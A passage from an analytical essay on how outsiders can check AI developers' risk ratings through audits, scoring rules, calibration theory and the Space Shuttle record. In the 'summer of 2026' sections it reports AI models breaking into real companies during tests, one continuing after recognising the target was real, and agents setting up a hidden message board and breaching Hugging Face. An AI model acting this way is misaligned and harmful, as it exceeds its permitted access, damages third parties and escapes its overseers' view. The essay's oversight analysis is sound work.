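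METR's published criticisms are some evidence that it isn't only trying to please Anthropic, since it called the company's evidence inadequate. But METR has agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion about risk in every review described here. That may be because the conclusions were all true, or because METR is reluctant to contradict the company on the point that matters most. Outsiders can't easily tell which, and the field is so small that it's hard to find a more detached reviewer. Of the people who worked on *Trust but Verify*, one has since joined Anthropic and another OpenAI.

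Evidence from pollution audits suggests that who chooses and pays the auditor matters a great deal. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit even when the true figure was higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. These auditors reported far more truthfully, and the factories polluted less.

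AI regulators could also assign auditors at random and pay them from a central fund. Repeating the measurements would be harder than it is for chimney emissions, because no instrument measures the probability of a catastrophe. A second auditor could still rerun a developer's tests, or contact survey participants whom the developer had not chosen to question.

Audits can also do harm if people rely on them too much. Suppose 10 of 100 models are dangerous, and an expensive safeguard would prevent half of them from causing a disaster. With the safeguard and no audit, five models cause disasters. If an auditor instead catches three of the ten, and the company stops using the safeguard on every model that passes, the seven it missed cause disasters. This happens even though the auditor caught some dangerous models and flagged no safe ones. A company or regulator should therefore not treat a passed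 audit as a reason to drop other protections unless the audit is known to catch most dangerous models.

Auditors may also be too slow. By the time METR finished its review of the automated research section in late April, Anthropic had already published a risk assessment for the more capable Mythos Preview, which the review did not cover. Even an auditor who finds a problem in time may have no power to do anything about it. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American advocacy group, told an interviewer that outside testers can't change what companies do without other tools to back them up (Broadband Breakfast, *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior*, 2026).

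Despite these problems, the reviews of Anthropic and DeepMind are a strong argument for audits. Without METR, outsiders would not have known that "very low" rested largely on a survey whose lowest answer was "less than 50 per cent". An audit is most useful when the auditor reports separately on the conclusion, the evidence and the developer's candour, because a bare "pass" would have hidden METR's most important finding in May.

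The next audits in the United States will come from the companies' voluntary accord with the White House. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that, after a meeting on 3 December 2026, the signatories agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month and to aim for an independent committee of each board to review compliance by 31 January. The companies will hire their own auditors, as the factories in Gujarat did.

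## Whether stated confidence can be checked against outcomes

An auditor examines the reasons for a developer's confidence. Experts can also be judged by comparing their past statements with what happened, which is the last method on Goldman's list. Weather forecasters can make this comparison every day. AI developers have published only a few ratings, which are vague and concern a catastrophe that has not happened.

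### Calibrated but uninformative

A forecaster is calibrated if events happen as often as her probabilities imply. If she gave a 30 per cent chance of rain on each of 200 days, it should have rained on about 60 of them. Dawid, in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), cites research showing that experienced weather forecasters are on the whole well calibrated. He adds that calibration alone doesn't make forecasts good. Someone who announced the long-run frequency of rain every day would also be calibrated, but nobody could use her forecasts to tell which days were more likely to be wet.

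Safety ratings can be calibrated without showing which models are more dangerous. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 models will cause serious harm. One developer gives every model a 1 per cent chance of doing so. Another gives 90 of the models a 10 per cent chance and the other 910 a 0.11 per cent chance. Nine of the 90 and one of the 910 turn out to be harmful. Both developers' forecasts are calibrated, but only the second developer's help identify the harmful models. A board that used them to hold back the 90 models would prevent nine of the ten harms.

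### Two ways to score a forecast

A scoring rule turns a forecast and its outcome into a number. The Brier score for a single forecast is

(*p* − *x*)²

where *p* is the stated probability, and *x* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The logarithmic score is −ln of the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever happened. With both rules, lower is better.

| Forecast | Brier, no event | Brier, event | Logarithmic, no event | Logarithmic, event |
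|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.9801 | 0.0101 | 4.61 |
| 0.01% | 0.00000001 | 0.9998 | 0.0001 | 9.21 |

Suppose one person gives an event a probability of 1 per cent and another gives it 0.01 per cent. If the event happens, the second person's Brier score is only 2 per cent worse than the first's, because both forecasts were almost as far from the truth as a forecast can be. Her logarithmic score is twice as bad. If the event doesn't happen, both people score close to zero under either rule.

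More forecasts don't help the Brier score much. If the true frequency is *q*, the average Brier score of someone who always says *p* is

(*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

If an event's true frequency is 1 per cent, a person who says 1 per cent gets an average Brier score of 0.0099. A person who says 0.01 per cent is wrong by a factor of a hundred but scores only about 1 per cent worse. Their average logarithmic scores are 0.056 and 0.092, so by that measure the second person does about 65 per cent worse.

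The formula also shows that the average is lowest when *p* equals *q*. A forecaster who wants the best expected score should therefore state her real credence, and the same holds for the logarithmic rule. But developers have other incentives. A developer that honestly reports a 1 per cent risk might have to give up a product launch, while understating the risk as 0.01 per cent would barely worsen its average Brier score.

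Foster and Hart's *Calibeating* (2023) recommends the Brier score over calibration for identifying expertise. The score splits into a calibration part and a refinement part, which measures how well the forecaster sorted the cases. In the paper's example, it rains every other day. One forecaster correctly alternates between 100 and 0 per cent, while another always says 50. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores are 0 and 0.25.

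The advantage nearly disappears under the Brier score when the event is rare. Of the two developers with 1,000 models, the one that found nine of the ten harmful models scores 0.0091, and the other scores 0.0099. Their logarithmic scores are further apart, at 0.037 and 0.056. The logarithmic rule is therefore better for rare dangers, but a single disaster can dominate a developer's record, and a developer that had given the disaster zero probability would get an infinitely bad score.

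### Twenty deployments without a catastrophe

Suppose a developer makes 20 deployments and rates each at a 0.1 per cent chance of catastrophe. A critic thinks the true figure is 5 per cent, and both treat the deployments as independent. The chance that all 20 avoid catastrophe is 0.999²⁰, or 98 per cent, on the developer's estimate and 0.95²⁰, or 36 per cent, on the critic's. That outcome is therefore only about 2.7 times as likely if the developer is right as it is if the critic is right.

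The probability of at least one catastrophe is 2 per cent on the developer's view and 64 per cent on the critic's, so a record containing one would favour the critic by about 32 to 1. An outsider who began by thinking the two equally likely to be right would be 73 per cent sure of the developer after a clean record, and 3 per cent sure after a catastrophe. She would therefore learn more from a catastrophe, which everybody is trying to prevent, than from a clean record.

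A developer could wait for a longer record, but the closer the critic's figure is to the developer's, the longer the wait. The table shows how many clean deployments would be needed to favour 0.1 per cent by 20 to 1.

| Critic's figure | Clean deployments needed |
|---|---|
| 5% | 60 |
| 1% | about 330 |
| 0.2% | about 3,000 |

### A coherent forecaster expects to be calibrated

Dawid proved that a forecaster with coherent credences, who learns each outcome before making the next forecast, must believe that their own forecasts are well calibrated. So a developer's belief that its own estimates are well calibrated doesn't show that they are.

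Let *p* be his forecast for a given day and *x* the outcome, again 1 or 0. Given everything he knows, he expects *x* − *p* to be zero on average, because *p* is his credence. This is true each day, whatever happened before, so he doesn't expect his errors to build up in either direction. The variance of his average error over *k* days can't exceed 1/(4*k*). After 10,000 forecasts, the standard deviation of that average is at most half a percentage point, and in the limit he is certain that his average forecast will match the frequency.

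A forecaster must also expect to be calibrated on any subset of days, as long as someone decides whether to include each day before learning its outcome. An outsider may therefore test a developer's calibration on all its ratings of models with a new dangerous ability, even if its overall record looks fine. She may not call the developer miscalibrated based only on ratings she selected because they went wrong.

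A developer's belief in its own calibration is therefore no evidence that it is calibrated. In a comment on Dawid's paper, Joseph Kadane stressed how little coherence requires. Someone who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and never on an even-numbered one is coherent. Kadane did not share Dawid's worry about the theorem. He thought it reasonable for forecasters to believe they would eventually learn whatever there was to learn, and pointed out that no finite run of bad forecasts contradicts a claim about the limit.

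Dawid was troubled that a coherent forecaster must assign zero probability to being miscalibrated, even though real forecasters often are. He concluded that a forecaster with a bad record should adjust or replace his probabilities, even though doing so is incoherent. He doubted that any coherent set of beliefs could allow for its own calibration record, but he didn't rule it out. Oakes (1985) proved that none can. Ordinary updating may not fix a developer's poor record, and the developer may have to change how it makes its estimates.

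The theorem also requires feedback, which developers don't get for some of their most important claims. When Anthropic says that hidden, pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely", nobody may ever find out whether it was right about that model. If Anthropic relies on the same kind of test for ten models in a row, it may be wrong about all ten for the same reason.

### Calibration without knowledge

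Even a good record of calibration may show very little. *Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) treats forecasting as a game against Nature. If the forecaster follows a fixed rule, some sequence of weather will make the forecasts miscalibrated. For example, it could rain whenever the forecaster gives a chance of rain below 50 per cent and stay dry otherwise.

If the forecaster chooses partly at random among nearby probabilities, no sequence of outcomes fixed in advance can exploit his choices. Foster and Vohra proved that this lets him bring his stated probabilities as close as he likes to the observed frequencies, whatever the weather. He needs only the record of past forecasts and outcomes, and no knowledge of meteorology.

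A developer that makes a long series of forecasts about events such as weekly security alerts could use Foster and Vohra's method to be well calibrated without understanding what causes the alerts. An outsider should therefore ask whether the developer's forecasts did better than repeating last year's rate. The method would help little with only 20 ratings of catastrophic risk, but 20 ratings are also too few to show that the developer is calibrated.

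### The Space Shuttle

The Space Shuttle is a rare case in which two groups gave very different probabilities for the same kind of disaster and the vehicle then flew often enough to test them. NASA managers put the chance of losing a Shuttle on a given flight at 1 in 100,000, while engineers put it at 1 in 100. Feynman noted in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* (1986) that at the managers' figure, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. The table compares the two estimates.

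| Record | Probability at 1 in 100,000 | Probability at 1 in 100 | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 safe flights before Challenger | 99.98% | 79% | managers, 1.3 to 1 |
| 24 safe flights, then one loss | 0.001% | 0.79% | engineers, about 790 to 1 |
| Two losses in 135 flights | about 1 in 1.1 million | 24% | engineers, about 260,000 to 1 |

On the morning of the Challenger launch, the record of losses slightly favoured the managers. (Brier scores would have hidden the difference even at the end. Over all 135 flights the managers score 0.0148 and the engineers 0.0146.)

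But NASA had more evidence than a count of losses. Hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the booster rockets on earlier flights. Officials noted that the erosion had reached only a third of the depth needed to break the seal, and called this a safety factor of three. Feynman replied that the seals were not supposed to erode, so any erosion was a sign that something was wrong. NASA also had a record of comparable rockets, which had failed 121 times in nearly 2,900 flights. Officials set that figure aside because those rockets had carried no crew. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) quotes NASA's former head of reliability as saying, "Statistics don't count for anything."

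The engineers' estimates look accurate in the table, but they may also have been too optimistic. NASA later used what it had learned from both accidents to estimate how dangerous the early flights had been. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) puts the risk on the first flight at about 1 in 12. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) found that the risk barely improved over the first 25 flights and fell substantially only after accidents had revealed the causes. At 1 in 12, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row is about 12 per cent, so NASA may have been lucky. The overall frequency of 1 in 68 is an average across flights of a vehicle that NASA kept changing. An AI developer's record has the same defect, since it will cover a series of different models.

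Benjamin and colleagues also estimate that just before the Challenger accident, the real risk was about five times what a detailed assessment of the known dangers would have given. They found a similar gap for nuclear power. An early study put the chance of a core melting at 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, but three such accidents have since occurred in about 15,000 reactor-years, or 1 in 5,000. The comparison is a little unfair, because the study concerned American reactors and only one of the accidents was in the United States. But two of the three accidents had causes the study left out.

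The gap between predicted and actual failure rates is clearest for new rockets. Cross and Vesely explain in *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data* that early flights fail much more often than predicted because analysts usually model a mature vehicle, whose early faults engineers have already found. A frontier AI model is also usually new when its developer publishes a rating for it.

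### The summer of 2026

Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from misaligned behaviour as "very low" in October 2025, and again in February, April and June 2026, each time with small qualifications. It disclosed on 30 July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. In each case Anthropic had told the model it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the model did have access because of a misunderstanding with an outside evaluation company.

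- Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with the same name as its fictional target. In four runs it broke in, and it reached a database holding several hundred rows of real data. It eventually recognised in all four that the system was real, and carried on.
- Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. It had reasoned early on that this would be a real attack if the internet was real, but decided that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026.
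- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

Anthropic regards these incidents as closer to operational failures than failures of alignment. Whether they count against its earlier ratings depends partly on how each rating defined the threat. The February rating, of Opus 4.6, included innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations, while the April rating, of Mythos Preview, excluded "honest mistakes". Attacking a real company in the belief that it is fictional is arguably an honest mistake, though Opus 4.7's decision to continue is harder to excuse. Neither Opus 4.6 nor Mythos Preview was involved in the incidents, so the fairest comparison is between the June rating of Mythos 5 and what Mythos 5 did.

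OpenAI's incident was more serious, but it gives outsiders even less stated confidence to check against the outcome. According to OpenAI's account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal research model that it never meant to release was mainly responsible, so there was no launch document containing a rating. OpenAI had built its experiments on the assumption that agents without internet access or a way to communicate would stay isolated, and that assumption failed.

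The assumption had failed long before the attack. An agent left a message for others on 12 May, and another reached the internet on 26 May. One of OpenAI's teams saw signs of both in late May. In early July the agents' activity brought down an internal service, and staff opened a security investigation, repaired the service and resumed the evaluations. OpenAI says that the leaders handling that response did not know about the message board or understand its significance. Within days the agents had rebuilt the board, and from 11 to 13 July they broke into Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. This only partly resembles the case of the eroded seals, because NASA's officials knew about the erosion and explained it away, while the people at OpenAI who needed the information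 seem not to have received it.

### Whether smaller incidents count

None of these incidents contradicts a claim that catastrophe is very unlikely, but they are evidence against the claim if they were more likely to happen if it is false than if it is true. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a "very low" rating is wrong. She also thinks incidents like these had a 10 per cent chance of happening if the rating was right and a 40 per cent chance if it was wrong. Her estimate that the rating is wrong should then rise to 31 per cent. If she thinks careless evaluations would have produced the incidents just as often whether the rating was right or wrong, her estimate should stay at 10 per cent.

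To choose between these figures, she has to look at which part of the safety argument an incident affects. In April Anthropic based its rating on assessments of whether the model would attempt something harmful and whether an attempt would succeed despite monitoring and security. For example, a 1 in 1,000 chance of an attempt and a 1 in 100 chance of success give a risk of 1 in 100,000. An incident that raises the chance of success to 1 in 10 makes the risk ten times as large, even if the model meant no harm.

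The summer's incidents are mostly evidence about monitoring and security. Anthropic's earliest breach dates from April, but the company found all three of its breaches only in late July, when OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to search its records. The two organisations it had managed to contact by 30 July hadn't noticed anything either. This weakens an argument made in April that earlier models would have shown warning signs after release if they had been pursuing dangerous goals. If a model with such goals would be noticed 90 per cent of the time, and a safe model never triggers an alarm, the absence of alarms multiplies the odds of safety by ten. It only doubles them if the dangerous model would be noticed half the time.

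These models ran without the safeguards on Anthropic's public products, which Anthropic says would have blocked the behaviour. That is a good reason not to treat the breaches as a sample of ordinary use. They are still relevant to Anthropic's ratings, which partly cover what happens when it runs models internally and in tests.

A rating can also turn out to be unjustified when no harm has occurred. After discovering that about 50,000 contractors had been using its models without the filters against biological weapons, Anthropic searched their 133 million exchanges and found no clearly concerning misuse. But The Next Web reports that Anthropic now says the risk in February was "low", not "very low" as it had published, because the original assessment had overlooked the contractors. Anthropic was right to revise the rating despite finding no such misuse, because it had learned that one of its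 reasons for the rating was false. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* similarly found the evidence for another February rating inadequate without waiting for any outcome.

### Forecasts that have resolved

Forecasts of what AI will be able to do can be checked much sooner than forecasts of catastrophe, and some prominent ones have been too low. In 2021 the researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of the best score an AI would achieve by June 2022 on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. The forecasters expected about 13 per cent, and the best model scored about 50 per cent.

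In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, who have outstanding records on other subjects, gave a 2.3 per cent chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave 8.6 per cent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Both groups did badly, with logarithmic scores of 3.8 for the superforecasters and 2.5 for the experts (lower is better). But one surprise is weak evidence of poor calibration, because events given a 2.3 per cent chance should happen about once in 43 times.

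Other people did better. The Cosmos Institute essay on probabilities of extinction credits researchers who bet early on scaling laws, the regular improvement of models as their size and training data increase. OpenAI forecast how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave, and half of its forecasts were within a factor of 1.5 of the observed rate. Those forecasts are closer to what a safety case needs than the bets on scaling laws are.

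For an inability argument, underestimating progress is more dangerous than overestimating it. A developer might argue that its model will stay harmless for a year because attackers can improve its performance only by a limited amount in that time. If attackers improve it faster than the developer assumed, the argument will fail before the year is over.

### Scoring what can be scored

Developers could publish probabilities for events whose outcomes will be known within months. Before a release, for example, a developer might give a 20 per cent chance that outside testers will get past its safeguards within 30 days, and a 5 per cent chance that an agent will access an outside system without permission by the end of the year. Developers could also forecast evaluation results, if they state the forecast before running the tests.

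A modest number of these forecasts would reveal more about a developer's calibration than decades of waiting for catastrophes. Suppose a developer rates 100 independent events at 5 per cent each and 15 of them happen. That result is about 1,100 times as likely if the true rate is 15 per cent as it is if the true rate is 5 per cent. *The calibration question* (1984) argues that calibration is a property of a person's whole body of opinion rather than of an opinion about one event, which supports treating such a record as evidence about the developer.

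The hardest part of checking stated confidence against outcomes is deciding what to count. Anthropic's disclosure could count as three incidents, six runs or 15 affected systems, and OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) covers all of it in one entry in a public incident monitor. Counting runs gives a rate of about 1 in 23,500, or six of the 141,006 that Anthropic reviewed, but four of those six were attacks on the same company.

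A developer may also be tempted to change the definition of failure after a bad result. American aviation regulators treated a crack in an engine's turbine blade as a failure. Feynman found that after many blades had cracked, NASA proposed counting only blades that broke completely, a definition under which no engine had yet failed.

Counting incidents could also reward developers for not looking for them. In June, Anthropic would have scored well on a forecast of no breaches, and it lost that score only because it searched its own records. A narrow outside investigation can likewise miss evidence. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only 7 to 13 July, which left out the warnings in May. A useful scheme would set in advance what counts as an incident and how much searching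 is required, and have an outsider judge the results.

### Whether the skill transfers

The Cosmos Institute essay makes the more basic objection that someone who is excellent at forecasting elections may be no good at forecasting an unprecedented catastrophe. Superforecasters earn their reputations on questions with short horizons, many similar past events and regular corrections, and a question about such a catastrophe has none of these. In the Covid pandemic, epidemiologists put hospital admissions data into models that they could test against actual deaths. The essay argues that nobody has a comparable model connecting experiments on deceptive AI with the probability of extinction.

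Predicting test results well is not enough reason to accept a developer's figure of 1 in 10,000 for catastrophe, because the two kinds of forecast could depend on quite different abilities. But a bad record should lower our confidence in that figure. A developer that is regularly too optimistic about events it sees every month, with feedback each time, is unlikely to be more accurate about one it has never seen.

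Scored forecasts can also support part of an estimate of how likely a catastrophe is. A misaligned model might have to attempt something harmful, escape its computing environment, avoid the monitors and then do enormous damage before anyone stopped it. Developers can test their forecasts about escapes and monitors against exercises and incidents. They can't do the same for forecasts of how much damage would follow or how often a model with hidden aims would make an attempt, so the objection still applies to those.

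An estimate built this way would also leave out routes to catastrophe that nobody had thought of. Benjamin and colleagues suggest adding a margin for these, based on how far earlier estimates fell short. Among rockets, the total risk at the start was about ten times the known risk for a Soviet family built under extreme time pressure, about three times for the American Atlas, and about equal for Delta, which reused proven technology. Three programmes are too few to show that haste was the reason, and AI developers have no history of catastrophes from which to calculate their own margin.
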